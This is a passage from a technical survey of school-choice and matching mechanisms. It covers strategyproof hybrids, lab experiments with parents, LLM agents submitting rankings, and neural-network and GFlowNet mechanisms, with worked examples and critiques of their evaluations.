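The third condition ensures that lying involves a loss. If a swap changes a student's lottery under a strategyproof rule, the truthful lottery must have been better for the student. This loss can outweigh the gain from lying under ψ if ψ runs rarely enough.

RSD and probabilistic serial (PS) meet all three conditions. In the earlier example with items a, b and c, student 3 ranks them b, a, c and sometimes gains under PS by reporting a, b, c. Suppose student 3 values b at 1, a at x and c at 0. The lie changes student 3's expected value by x/3 − 1/4 under PS and by x/3 − 1/3 under RSD. In a hybrid, the change is x/3 − 1/3 + β/12, so student 3 gains only if x > 1 − β/4. The hybrid also reduces envy. Under RSD, student 1's chance of getting a or b is 1/6 lower than student 3's, and the hybrid reduces this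 gap to (1 − β)/6.

| Share of PS (β) | The lie pays if x is above | Largest envy shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never pays | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.133 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

With a small share of PS, only a student who likes a almost as much as b gains from this lie.

Mixing RSD with RM doesn't work, because RM isn't upper invariant. As we saw earlier, with even a small share of RM, students who care about little except their first choice can gain by lying. Partial strategyproofness is meant to prevent this for exactly those students, so the mixture's degree of strategyproofness falls to 0. Mennle and Seuken show that RM fails the third condition too.

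The Boston mechanism, which serves first choices first, has the same problem when mixed with RSD. A variant in which students skip schools that are already full meets all the conditions.

If ψ gives a better table than φ for some set of lists, the hybrid's table is better than φ's and worse than ψ's. Mennle and Seuken also give an algorithm that finds the largest β for a required degree r and market size. The designer still has to choose r by guessing how close in value each person's choices are. If a building has many nearly identical flats, most families may value their second choice at more than 90% of their first, and a guarantee with r = 0.9 would protect few of them.

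### What parents did under three rules

Freer and colleagues tested DA, EADA and RM on 324 parents in and around Colchester, England, between July 2024 and July 2025. Each rule was tested on 108 parents, in six groups of 18. They also tested DA on 216 university students. Two of the seven schools had four seats and five had two. Participants earned £55 for their first choice, £40 for their second, and so on down to £2 for their last.

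For each school, participants saw the number of seats, how many others had higher priority there and how many others liked it best. They didn't see anyone else's full ranking, and they submitted only one list that counted. Under EADA, the experimenters applied the waivers automatically.

To estimate the outcomes, Freer and colleagues combined lists from different groups into 10,000 simulated groups for each rule:

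| | DA | EADA | RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who reported truthfully | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Average rank if everyone were truthful | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
| Average rank with the actual lists | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Average rank of the worst-placed parent | 6.80 | 6.94 | 5.86 |
| Parents with justified envy | 14% | 29% | 51% |
| Pareto-efficient matchings | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| Parents whose lie got them a worse school | 13% | 27% | 41% |
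| Parents whose lie got them a better school | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The differences in truth-telling are small enough to be due to chance. Lying worsened the average rank most under RM, but RM still placed people about half a rank better than DA. EADA's average rank was only 0.10 better than DA's, which is not statistically significant, and its share of parents with justified envy was twice as high as DA's. If everyone had been truthful, none of the 18 participants would have had justified envy under DA, two would have under EADA, and six would have under RM.

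The university students were about as truthful as the parents: 26% told the truth when playing for the same money, and 18% when playing for half as much. But they made obvious mistakes more often. Some participants had high enough priority to be sure of a place at their favourite school if they ranked it first. A third of the university students in this position ranked another school first, compared with 8% of the parents under DA and EADA. The parents' lies therefore seem more deliberate. Parents who lied often moved a seemingly unattainable school down the list or a popular school up.

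Participants who did better on a reasoning test were less truthful. Under EADA they also tended to get worse schools, though this was statistically significant with only one of two versions of the test score. Freer and colleagues suggest that people who look for a clever lie may harm themselves when profitable lies are hard to find. All the groups used the same set of preferences and priorities, so the gaps between the rules could be larger or smaller with a different set.

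### Why an earlier experiment favoured EADA

Cerrone and colleagues had found much larger benefits. In their main experiment, 500 people played in groups of five, with five schools of one seat each. Some used DA, and the rest used one of three versions of EADA, which applied waivers only to people who consented, to everyone who didn't object, or to everybody.

| | DA | EADA, by consent | EADA, unless they object | EADA, enforced |
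|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient matchings | 6% | 44% | 55% | 80% |
| Truthful reports | 44% | 71% | 68% | 62% |

Only 52% consented to the waiver when they had to opt in, and 55% when consent was the default, although the instructions said a waiver would never affect their own assignment. Enforcing the waivers made more matchings efficient but reduced truth-telling. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may have resented losing the choice, but the experiment couldn't test this.

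No one in this experiment's market could gain by lying under EADA. Cerrone and colleagues therefore tested the version of EADA with consent in two other markets, where some participants could gain by lying. Truth-telling was still more common under EADA, at 70% against 55% in one market and 64% against 55% in the other. They suggest that people report truthfully when a rule is too complicated to manipulate. However, most parents in Colchester lied, although they also faced a complicated rule.

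Several differences in design could explain the gap between the two experiments:

| | Cerrone and colleagues | Freer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants under EADA | Mostly from a university participant pool | Parents |
| Group size | 5 | 18 |
| Information | Everyone's preferences and priorities | Own priorities and each school's popularity |
| Rounds | 20 | 1 |

Freer and colleagues replaced some of the parents' lists with truthful ones to see how much truth-telling matters. The share of efficient matchings under EADA rose from 3% with the actual lists to 12% when half the lists were truthful, 33% when 70% were and 72% when 90% were. Low truth-telling therefore explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because Cerrone and colleagues found that 80% of matchings under enforced EADA were efficient even though only 62% of reports were truthful.

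Group size is a likely reason for the rest. If each person tells the truth with probability 0.7, independently of the others, everyone is truthful 17% of the time in a group of five, but less than 0.2% of the time in a group of 18. Cerrone and colleagues also deliberately chose a main market in which EADA had a lot to improve. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because truth-telling in their experiment fell during the first few rounds.

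The experiments also measured stability differently, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Cerrone and colleagues found no significant difference in stability overall between EADA and DA, but they counted EADA's intended matchings as stable because of the waivers. Freer and colleagues counted every student with justified envy.

### The value of strategyproofness when people lie anyway

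Cerrone and colleagues conclude that districts could relax strategyproofness without harming families who don't know how to strategize, but Freer and colleagues conclude that DA is still the best choice for a district that wants to protect such families and can accept some inefficiency. Both teams agree that strategyproofness doesn't make people tell the truth.

This weakens a usual argument for strategyproof rules, that the district can learn what families want from their lists. If three-quarters of families misreport, as in Colchester, estimates that treat lists submitted under DA as true preferences could be wrong, including the estimates of how many students in New York could move to a better school. We can't tell how wrong they are, because many misreports swap schools that the family had little chance of getting.

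Strategyproofness also keeps families from gaining at others' expense by lying, and this protection doesn't depend on anyone being truthful. In the experiment, parents gained by lying only under RM, where 6% got a better school that way. Nobody gained by lying under EADA, although at least one participant in each group could have moved from their third choice to their second by doing so. Parents may learn to find such gains if they use EADA for years and share what they learn, but a single-round experiment can't test this.

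DA also protected parents from their own mistakes. About one lie in six changed the liar's school under DA, compared with more than one in three under EADA and three in five under RM. Strategyproofness doesn't guarantee this protection, because a lie can still seriously harm the person who tells it. Freer and colleagues leave open whether DA offers this protection in general.

A district where priorities are legal rights therefore has good reason to keep DA. RM is a serious option where priorities matter little, because it gave people better places even though most of them lied. EADA is most attractive where the district can persuade most people to be truthful.

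### Language models as participants

People may soon let AI agents fill in these forms for them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents who knew the rule and everyone's preferences submitted rankings of five partners. They ran each setting 100 times, and took the instructions for DA and EADA and three of the five markets from Cerrone and colleagues' experiment.

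In the two markets where lying can pay under EADA, the agents were much more truthful than people:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| DA | about 55% | 95% |
| EADA | about 70% | 87% |

The agents were more truthful under the strategyproof rule, whereas people had been more truthful under EADA. The EADA comparison isn't exact, because the people could refuse the waivers and the agents couldn't. Under RSD, 99% to 100% of the agents' reports were truthful.

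Strategyproofness didn't always produce this result. Gemini was usually less truthful under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, than under EADA, while GPT-5.2 was usually more truthful. Describing the same problem as a job market instead of a school or nursery market also made the agents less truthful. Some agents named the rule or mentioned that truth-telling was the best strategy, although neither was in the prompt. They may have relied on what they learned about well-known rules in training, and might do worse with an unfamiliar one.

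A formal rule also produced stable matchings more often than negotiation did. When agents talked in random pairs for up to 30 rounds, at most 60% of the matchings in any setting were stable, compared with at least 86% under DA.

The agents often lied successfully under the Boston mechanism, but their lies under EADA usually got them a worse partner or made no difference. With five options there are only 120 possible lists, so an agent that could run EADA could test every list against the others' true preferences and submit the best one. The study ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting turned off, so agents that reason more carefully might find more of the lies that get them a better partner.

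## Training a neural network to trade stability or envy against incentives

The compromise rules so far edit or mix rules that economists designed by hand. A designer can instead assign a penalty to each kind of bad result and let a computer search for a rule with a low total penalty. The rule is a neural network, a formula with many thousands of adjustable numbers, that takes in everyone's rankings and produces a table of match probabilities. Training gradually changes the numbers to reduce the average penalty over many artificial markets.

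Much of the research on machine learning and matching instead studies how to learn people's unknown preferences from experience and then run deferred acceptance (DA) on the estimates. In *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2026), a platform matches people repeatedly and receives a noisy rating after each match. It can stop collecting ratings once they determine the stable matching that is best for one side, even if some rankings are still unclear. Suppose firm X prefers worker 1 and firm Y prefers worker 2. Once the ratings show that worker 1 prefers X, the platform can match 1 with X and 2 with Y without learning which firm worker 2 prefers. *Islands of Stability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons between partners instead of ratings, and applies the idea to assigning tasks to language models. *Putting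 Gale & Shapley to Work* (Hosseini, Roy and Zhang, 2024) considers markets where only one side's preferences are uncertain. If the stable matching is unique in a strong sense, DA is at least as likely to find it from faulty estimates when the side with known preferences proposes as when the uncertain side does. None of these methods changes the incentives that DA creates, and Athanasopoulos and colleagues assume that people report their ratings truthfully.

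### Penalties for instability and for profitable lies

In 2021, Ravindranath and colleagues trained a neural network for markets where workers and firms both have preferences. No stable rule is strategyproof for both sides, so they looked for rules that come close to being both stable and strategyproof.

The network receives each ranking as evenly spaced values. If a worker accepts all four firms, their values are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Staying unmatched counts as 0, and unacceptable firms get negative values. The network produces two tables of positive scores, then divides one by its row totals and the other by its column totals. The smaller number in each cell becomes the probability of that match. No row or column then sums to more than 1, so an administrator can always draw matchings with these probabilities. The network also sets the probability to zero wherever either side finds the other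 unacceptable.

Let v(w, f) be worker w's value for firm f. The worker's average gain from being able to switch to f whenever f is better than the partner drawn is

G(w, f) = the sum of P(w, g) × max(v(w, f) − v(w, g), 0) over all of w's possible partners g, including nobody.

The firm's gain G(f, w) has the same form. The instability of the pair is the product

G(w, f) × G(f, w),

and with equal numbers on both sides, the instability of the whole table is the sum over all pairs divided by the number of workers. It is zero exactly when the table is ex ante stable.

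This measure can count a lottery over stable matchings as unstable. It does so for the earlier coin toss between the stable matching that is best for the three workers and the one that is best for the three firms. With values of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, worker 1 and firm Y each gain 1/6 on average, so the pair's instability is 1/36, although the two never want each other in the same draw. Sugano's measure gives this lottery a score of zero. Training a network on the product therefore favors one stable matching over a coin toss, even if the coin toss would be fairer to the two sides.

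The second penalty is regret, the most that participant i could gain by lying. In the notation used earlier for strategyproofness,

regretᵢ(R) = the largest value of fᵢ(R′)(k) − fᵢ(R)(k),

over every list that i could submit instead of the true one and every k up to the number of partners i finds acceptable. Student 3's lie under probabilistic serial, for example, raised the chance of a top-two item from 3/4 to 5/6, which is a regret of 1/12. If a participant's best outcome is worth 1 and their worst 0, no lie can raise their expected value by more than their regret.

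The loss that training reduces is

λ × average instability + (1 − λ) × average regret,

where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. The two averages are in different units, so λ = 1/2 doesn't make stability and honesty equally important. A designer has to train networks with several values of λ and compare the results.

For each participant in each artificial market, the computer tries every lie, finds the one with the highest regret, and adjusts the network so that this lie benefits the participant less. Ravindranath and colleagues trained on about 51 million markets with four workers and four firms, then tested the trained networks on 204,800 new markets. Training took 4.6 hours per setting on one graphics processor.

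### What the four-by-four experiments found

With λ = 0, the loss ignores instability, and the network learned a rule with almost no regret and about as much instability as random serial dictatorship (RSD). With λ close to 1, it learned something close to DA. Intermediate values gave more useful rules. When rankings were random or only weakly correlated, some of these rules had much smaller gains from lying than DA and very little extra instability. When many participants shared the same ranking, some were much more stable than RSD and had very little regret. The learned rules also did better than mixtures that run DA with some probability and RSD otherwise.

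With λ at 0.8 or above, participants did about as well as under DA, assuming everyone was truthful. With small values of λ, they did worse than under RSD. Part of the reason may be that the network never assigns anyone an unacceptable partner. RSD sometimes does, because here it puts workers and firms in one random order, and whoever comes first picks a partner, who can't refuse. The study adds these unwanted matches to RSD's instability score.

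RSD is a weak benchmark for stability, since Sugano's best three-by-three lotteries are just as strategyproof and much more stable. So a network that is more stable than RSD but has slight regret may still be worse than an exactly strategyproof rule. A designer could train a network on the three-by-three market with Sugano's measure and see how close it comes to the known optimum.

### Why low average regret is not a guarantee

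An average regret of 0.001 could mean that everyone can gain a tenth of a percentage point by lying, or that one participant in 1,000 can lie to raise their chance of a top choice from 0% to 100%.

Ravindranath and colleagues prove that a rule with an expected regret of exactly zero is strategyproof, except perhaps for sets of lists that have no chance of occurring. But training only pushes regret towards zero, and a test only estimates it from a sample of markets. Even if everyone accepts every partner, eight participants with 24 possible rankings each have about 110 billion possible sets of lists. If a test of 204,800 random markets found no profitable lie, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one market in 68,000 contains one, and only for markets that resemble the artificial ones. Real participants also don't face markets drawn at random, and someone who has a copy of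 the network and a good idea of the other lists can run the same search for lies that the trainers ran.

This search also limits the size of the market. There are 120 ways to rank four firms and the option of staying unmatched. With ten firms there are about 40 million, and the computer would have to try them for every participant in every sample market. Ravindranath and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck and suggest finding promising lies with the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. This is difficult because rankings change in jumps. A search that skips some lies may also underestimate the true regret.

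Larger markets are much easier to handle when a network is penalised only for instability. In *WeaveNet for Approximating Two-sided Matching Problems*, Sone, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find stable matchings that treat the two sides equally, which is an NP-hard problem. They did not penalise profitable lies. With 20 or 30 participants on each side, the network performed about as well as the best algorithms designed for the problem. They also demonstrated it with 100 on each side, where each participant has about 9 × 10^157 possible rankings.

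Sone and colleagues also note that simple fully connected networks, the type Ravindranath and colleagues used, work for only one market size and can give different results if the participants are renumbered. WeaveNet avoids both problems by processing every participant's list with the same small network. A result by Sugano suggests that treating participants symmetrically in this way need not have a downside. Averaging an exactly strategyproof rule over all ways of renaming the participants keeps it strategyproof and can't increase instability on Sugano's measure.

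### Learning who chooses first

A designer can avoid the search for lies by allowing the network to produce only strategyproof rules. *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) does this with serial dictatorship. Its network, NeuralSD, uses public facts about the workers and firms to score the participants, then ranks them by score. The participants choose partners in that order. Their preference lists don't affect the order, so the rule is strategyproof for the same reason as RSD. A participant whom someone else has already picked can't undo the match by lying either.

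The designer supplies examples of good matchings rather than a penalty for instability, and training searches for orders that reproduce them. A small change in the scores usually leaves the order unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. During training, Maruo and colleagues therefore replace the sorting with a smooth approximation and carry out the choices as a series of matrix operations. After training, the rule sorts the scores normally and runs an ordinary serial dictatorship, so its guarantee is exact.

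The guarantee covers lies about preferences but not lies about the public facts. If the order depended on a family's address, for example, the family could gain by giving a false one. Maruo and colleagues assume that the rankings in the examples are truthful, but a designer who takes them from past matchings may be using lists that people submitted under a rule that rewarded lying.

In the experiments, the learned order was only slightly better than a random one. When the examples were stable matchings and each side had ten participants, 11.1% of all worker–firm pairs were blocking pairs under the learned order, compared with 12.3% under RSD. With 200 participants on each side and a network trained on markets of 40, the shares were 9.0% and 9.4%, a difference of about 160 pairs out of 40,000. With three on each side, there are only 720 possible orders, so the researchers could check which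 ones came closest to the example. The network's order was one of these 46% of the time, compared with 42% for a random order.

The artificial data should have made the task easy, because participants' public characteristics completely determined their preferences. Each participant had ten such characteristics and preferred partners whose characteristics were closest to their own. A rule could therefore ignore the submitted lists, work out the preferences from the characteristics and run DA. It would be both stable and strategyproof, because nobody's list would affect the outcome. Maruo and colleagues deliberately exclude such rules, which would work badly where public characteristics predict preferences poorly. But the gains were small even with such informative characteristics, which suggests that the order of choice has limited influence on stability.

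### Menus that ignore a student's own list

MenuNet, proposed by Sun and Yokoo, is for school choice, where priorities are fixed and only students can misreport. For each student, a network takes the other students' preferences, all the priorities and the number of seats at each school, and outputs the probability that each school is open to that student. The student's own preference list determines only which of the open schools they get.

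Suppose student i lists schools s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and school sⱼ is open to them with probability pⱼ. Their chance of getting sⱼ is

P(i, sⱼ) = pⱼ × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pⱼ₋₁).

This is the probability that sⱼ is open and every school above it on the list is closed. A student gets no place if every school on her list is closed. If Ana ranks the schools A, B, C and they are open to her with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 1, she gets them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If she puts B first, her chance of B rises to 0.4 and her chance of A falls to 0.3, while her chance of C stays the same.

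Sun and Yokoo use swaps like this one to prove that the rule is strategyproof. Take two neighbouring schools on a list, c and d, which are open with probabilities p and q and which the student values at v(c) and v(d). Let α be the probability that every school above them is closed. With c first, the two schools add

α[p·v(c) + (1 − p)·q·v(d)]

to the student's expected value. With d first, they add

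α[q·v(d) + (1 − q)·p·v(c)].

The first amount minus the second is α·p·q·[v(c) − v(d)], which is never negative if the student prefers c. The swap doesn't change the student's chances at any other school. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order turns any false list into the true one, and no swap hurts the student. The menu stays the same throughout because the student's own list is not an input to the network.

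Every strategyproof rule without a lottery, including DA, gives each student a menu of schools that depends only on the other students' lists, and a student who submits a true list gets the best school on that menu. Under DA, the resulting assignments never exceed a school's seats. A network's assignments can exceed them, so its training has to discourage this.

The proof covers only one student lying alone. Each student's report affects the other students' menus, so the proof doesn't rule out two friends helping each other by both lying.

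### How MenuNet measures envy and waste

Sun and Yokoo tested MenuNet on markets where each school has a target enrolment and the schools together may exceed their targets by a total of k students. Stable matchings may not exist under such limits, so Sun and Yokoo trained the network to keep envy and waste low and spread them evenly.

Let Vᵢ be the expected value of student i's lottery. Student i's envy towards student j at school s is

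P(j, s) × max(v(i, s) − Vᵢ, 0)

if i has higher priority than j at s, and zero otherwise. A student's total envy is the sum over all other students and schools, divided by the number of students.

This formula can miss envy that families would notice. Suppose Ana values schools A, B and C at 1, 0.4 and 0 and has an even chance of A or C. Her expected value is 0.5, more than the 0.4 she assigns to B, so the formula records no envy if a student with lower priority is certain to get B. Yet in half of the draws Ana gets C and has justified envy of that student. The formula used by Ravindranath and colleagues would count this envy because it compares B with each school that Ana might get.

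Student i's waste at school s is

max(v(i, s) − Vᵢ, 0) × min(1, free seats at s + unused extra places),

where the free seats are those below the school's target and the extra places are what remains of k, both calculated from expected enrolment. A student's total waste is the average over schools.

The loss penalises low student welfare, enrolment above the targets, envy and waste. For envy and waste, it penalises the average of the squares, the approximate maximum for any student, and the variance between students. Making students who have no envy somewhat envious could reduce the variance, but the other two terms discourage this.

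### Results for 100 to 2,000 students

The test markets had ten schools and between 100 and 2,000 students, with seats for 60% of the students and extra places for another 5%. Training MenuNet for 1,000 students took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Across these sizes, MenuNet produced less envy than RSD and less waste than DA, and it spread both envy and waste more evenly among students. Student welfare was slightly lower under MenuNet than under either rule.

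The comparison favors MenuNet because it beats each baseline on the measure where that baseline is weakest. RSD has more envy because it ignores priorities, and DA has more waste because it is designed to avoid justified envy. A district could toss a coin to choose between DA and RSD. This mixture would be strategyproof for students and would probably have less envy than RSD and less waste than DA. Sun and Yokoo compare MenuNet only with the two rules separately, so it isn't clear that a district needs a network to get this kind of compromise.

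The comparison also depends on how the baselines were adapted. The DA baseline divides the extra places evenly among the schools before using any lists, so unpopular schools get places that nobody wants. A district could instead give more of the extra places to schools that were popular the year before. The rule would still be strategyproof for this year's students and might waste fewer places.

As described in the paper, RSD limits total enrolment across all schools but not how far each school exceeds its target. With 1,000 students, the first 650 could all get their first choice, even if most of them chose the same school. If the code follows this description, part of RSD's welfare advantage comes from a looser limit than the one applied to MenuNet. Sun and Yokoo suggest a further comparison with strategyproof rules designed for particular kinds of constraints.

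### When the draw overfills a school

MenuNet's training penalises expected enrolment above the limit but doesn't forbid it. Sun and Yokoo report negligible violations in a few markets. If a table breaks the limit on average, every lottery that produces it must sometimes break the limit in an actual draw.

Meeting the limit on average isn't enough either if the administrator draws each student's place separately. Suppose 1,000 students each have a 6.5% chance of a place at each of ten schools, and each school has a target of 60 students. Expected enrolment is 65 per school, or 50 students over target in total, which is exactly the limit in the experiments. With independent draws, some schools end up well above 65 and others below 60, and the total excess averages about 62 students.

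A coordinated draw solves this problem. For the limit Sun and Yokoo tested, any table that meets the limit on average has a lottery that meets it in every draw. A draw meets the limit if it rounds each school's expected enrolment, and the combined expected enrolment of the schools that are above target on average, up or down to a whole number. These requirements apply to single columns of the table or to one block of columns, so they meet Budish and colleagues' condition for constraints that a lottery can always respect. Sun and Yokoo warn that a table may meet a limit on average and still have no such lottery, and this warning does apply to more complicated limits, such as overlapping quotas for regions and groups.

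The coordinated draw gives each student the chances in the table, so the rule remains strategyproof. It can stop being strategyproof if the table breaks the limit and officials move students afterwards. Suppose A and B are certain to be open to Ana, and A is also certain to be open to Ben, who wants it too. A has one seat, so the officials toss a coin and send the loser to C. If Ana truthfully ranks A first, she has an even chance of A or C. If she ranks B first, she is certain to get B, which is better for her if her gain from getting B instead of C is more than half her gain from getting A instead of C.

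Training makes large clashes like this unlikely, but once officials correct draws, the proof no longer applies to the rule that families face. The district can keep the guarantee by accepting an occasional overfull school. It can also train the network with a lower limit than the real one, but this leaves some places empty.

### Checking a learned rule

Anyone who has to approve a learned rule should get answers to five questions:

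- Which envy does the score measure? The developers should also report how many students have justified envy in the matchings actually drawn, because a low training score can hide it. Where there are no priorities, the relevant test is sd-envy-freeness.
- Whose incentives does the rule protect? A guarantee may cover both sides or only the students, and it may depend on public facts that somebody can falsify. If this year's lists will train next year's network, families who apply again may also have a reason to lie now.
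- Are the figures averages or worst cases? For a penalty-trained network, the developers should report the largest regret they found, the share of participants who could gain, and how they searched for lies. They should repeat the search on lists from the district itself.
- Can the administrator carry out every draw? The answer should include how often schools overfill, by how many students, and what officials do about it. If they move anyone, the developers need to test incentives again with that step included.
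- Which baselines does the rule beat? They should face the same seat limits as the network and include mixtures of DA and RSD. For very small markets, they should also include the best exactly strategyproof rule that a linear program can find.

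## Generating matchings with samplers and language models

The networks described so far produce probabilities, from which an administrator draws a matching. Other systems produce the matching itself. A generative flow network builds a matching one pair at a time, sampling at random so that better matchings are more likely. A language model takes everyone's rankings as text and writes out the matching.

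### How a generative flow network works

The designer gives every complete matching x a positive reward R(x). The network should then draw x with probability

R(x) / (the sum of R over all possible matchings).

In a small market, a computer can do this exactly by listing every matching. With 20 students and 20 items, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings, too many to sum over. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) avoids the sum by learning which pair to add to the matching next.

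For each partial matching s, the network learns a "flow" F(s), which is the amount of final reward that passes through s on the way to complete matchings. It also learns the probability P(s′ | s) of moving from s to s′ by adding one pair. Pairs can join a matching in any order, so the method needs a backward probability B(s | s′) too, the chance that s was the step before s′. The flows are consistent if

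F(s) × P(s′ | s) = F(s′) × B(s | s′)

for every step, and F(x) = R(x) for every complete matching. A network that meets these conditions draws matchings exactly in proportion to their rewards. During training, the computer builds many matchings, compares the logarithms of the two sides at each step, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference.

Tasnim, Acar and Ghebreab (2025), in *EMERGENT*, used this method to assign items to students when there are no priorities. Their reward is

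R(x) = 1 / (1 + the rank sum of x).

In the running example, Ana and Ben rank the schools A, B, C and Cleo ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the network starts by assigning Ana to A. It can then assign Ben to B and Cleo to C, for a rank sum of 5 and a reward of 1/6, or Ben to C and Cleo to B, for a rank sum of 7 and a reward of 1/8. From there, a perfectly trained network therefore produces the better matching with probability 4/7.

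The reward has no term for lying, but Tasnim and colleagues expected the randomness of the draw to reduce the gain from lying anyway.

### How EMERGENT compared with older rules

The main tests used markets with three, five or seven students, an equal number of items, and random rankings. Tasnim and colleagues compared EMERGENT with random serial dictatorship (RSD), probabilistic serial (PS) and the rank-minimizing rule (RM). They measured incentives with the incentive ratio, which is the most a student could expect to get by lying, divided by what the student expects from telling the truth. A ratio of 1 means lying doesn't help.

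EMERGENT's average rank was clearly better than RSD's and close to PS's. Its incentive ratio was lower than PS's and RM's at all three sizes, but only RSD's was exactly 1.

The study also combines the two measures into a single score. Let e be a rule's efficiency, measured by 1 divided by the average rank and rescaled so that RSD has 0 and RM has 1. Let m be its incentive ratio, rescaled in the same way. The score is the distance from an ideal rule with e = 1 and m = 0:

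√((1 − e)² + m²).

EMERGENT had the lowest distance with three and five students, but not with seven.

This score favors compromises. RSD has e = 0 and m = 0, and RM has e = 1 and m = 1, so both are at distance 1 by definition. Choosing between them by coin toss would give a result about halfway on both measures, at a distance of roughly 0.7. The study doesn't include such a mixture, so its scores don't show that a network is better than choosing between RSD and RM at random.

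In the incentive tests with five and seven students, the researchers checked only some of the students and a random sample of their possible lies, so they may have missed the most profitable lies. They could have checked every lie for an exact sampler, because seven students have about 35,000 possible lies between them and a computer can list all 5,040 matchings. The incentive ratios also depend on how much each item is worth to a student, and the paper doesn't give the values it used.

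With three students there are only 216 possible sets of preference lists, and the network trained on 4,000 examples, so almost none of the test markets were new to it. Tasnim and colleagues also tested this network on markets of up to seven students, where it still produced fairly low average ranks. They acknowledge that EMERGENT has no theoretical guarantee against lying, and they leave real preference data, much larger markets, stability and envy-freeness to future work.

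### An exact calculation for Ana, Ben and Cleo

With three students, two of the six matchings have a rank sum of 5, two have 6 and two have 7, so their rewards are 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8. These rewards are so close that a perfect sampler would choose among the matchings almost evenly. Its average rank would be 1.97, compared with 2 for a completely random matching and 1.78 for RSD.

The problem is worse in larger markets. With seven students and random rankings, this reward would give an average rank of about 3.9, compared with 4 for a random matching and about 2 for RSD. EMERGENT did better than RSD, so its network must have sampled good matchings much more often than the plain reward implies.

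One way to do this is to lower the "temperature" T, a setting that controls how strongly the sampler prefers high rewards. Tasnim and colleagues show that a lower temperature improves the average rank but also increases the gain from lying. They don't give the temperature used for their main results. If we assume the sampler raises each reward to the power 1/T, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to the tenth power.

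The table compares five rules. The last column covers the case where Cleo falsely reports her ranking as A, B, C. All three lists are then identical, every matching has a rank sum of 6, and each rule gives her a one-third chance of each school. We set her value for A at 1 and for B at 0.

| Rule | Average rank | Ana's chance of A | Cleo's chance of A | Cleo's lie pays if C is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
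| Sampler, T = 1 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Sampler, T = 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| RSD | 1.78 | 0.33 | 0.33 | never pays |
| RM 23% of the time, otherwise RSD | 1.75 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| RM | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

At T = 1, the sampler is worse than RSD on average rank and incentives. At T = 0.1, its average rank is slightly better than RSD's, but Cleo is less than half as likely as Ana to get A, though both rank it first, so the table of probabilities is not sd-envy-free. Cleo can also double her chance of A to one-third by lying.

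The mixture of RM and RSD has the same average rank as the colder sampler, but it produces less envy and gives Cleo less reason to lie. It also never draws a Pareto-inefficient matching, whereas the sampler at T = 0.1 draws one 4% of the time. A sampler can draw any matching with a positive reward, including those in which two students would both gain by swapping.

One example can't show that mixtures are always better than samplers. It does show that a developer should include them in the comparison.

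### Why randomness doesn't remove the reason to lie

RSD is also random, but it draws the order of students without using their lists. In a GFlowNet, Cleo's list affects the reward of every matching, and therefore the probability of sampling it.

As under RM, she can raise her chance of A by ranking C last, because matchings that give her C then score worse on rank. Sampling reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

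In this example the lie raises her chance of A at every temperature. If she tells the truth, she gets A only in the matchings with a rank sum of 6. Her chance is below one-third because 1/7, raised to any positive power, is less than the average of 1/6 and 1/8 raised to that power. A student who cares about little except A therefore always gains from the lie. On Mennle and Seuken's scale, the sampler's degree of strategyproofness is 0, as it is for a mixture that includes RM.

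The lie stops working only when the lists have no effect. Everyone then has an equal chance of getting each option, and the average rank in this market is 2.

### Adding a penalty for instability or envy

To favor stability, a designer could reduce a matching's reward for each blocking pair. Suppose again that all three schools give priority to Cleo, then Ana, then Ben. The sampler at T = 0.1 draws the only stable matching 8% of the time. Dividing the reward by 10 for each blocking pair raises this to 62%, and dividing it by 600 for each pair raises it to 99%.

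Even then, one draw in 100 would violate somebody's priority, whereas deferred acceptance (DA) finds the stable matching every time. If the sampler allowed only stable matchings, it would produce the same result as DA in this market, but more slowly. In markets with several stable matchings, the sampler could choose among them at random, but if both sides have preferences, some participants could still gain by lying about theirs, as under any stable rule.

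Penalties could be more useful where no stable matching exists. In the earlier example with two schools and money for only one place, every matching has either justified envy or waste. A designer could decide how bad each is and set the sampler's penalties accordingly.

The reward can also count the students who envy somebody after the draw, but it can't measure sd-envy, which depends on the probabilities of all the matchings. Suppose all three students rank the schools A, B, C. Every matching then has a rank sum of 6 and leaves two students envious, so a rule that always gives A to Ana gets the same rewards as a fair lottery.

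The same is true of regret, the most a student can gain by lying, because it compares the chances under two different lists. To reduce sd-envy or regret, the developers would have to estimate these chances during training and add a penalty to the loss, as Ravindranath and colleagues did. Training would again require the slow search for lies, and the impossibility theorems would still apply.

### Asking a language model for a stable matching

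An administrator can paste preference lists into a language model that has had no special training and ask for a stable matching. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, tested how well this works with seven models.

They created 300 markets with 10, 20 or 50 participants on each side. Half had random rankings. In the other half, everyone on one side had the same ranking, so there was only one stable matching, and the other side could find it by choosing partners in the order of that ranking. The models had to produce a stable matching, repair an unstable one, judge whether a given matching was stable, and answer simple questions about the lists. These were their success rates over all sizes:

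| Model | Produce | Repair | Judge | Simple questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 61% | 92% | over 99% |
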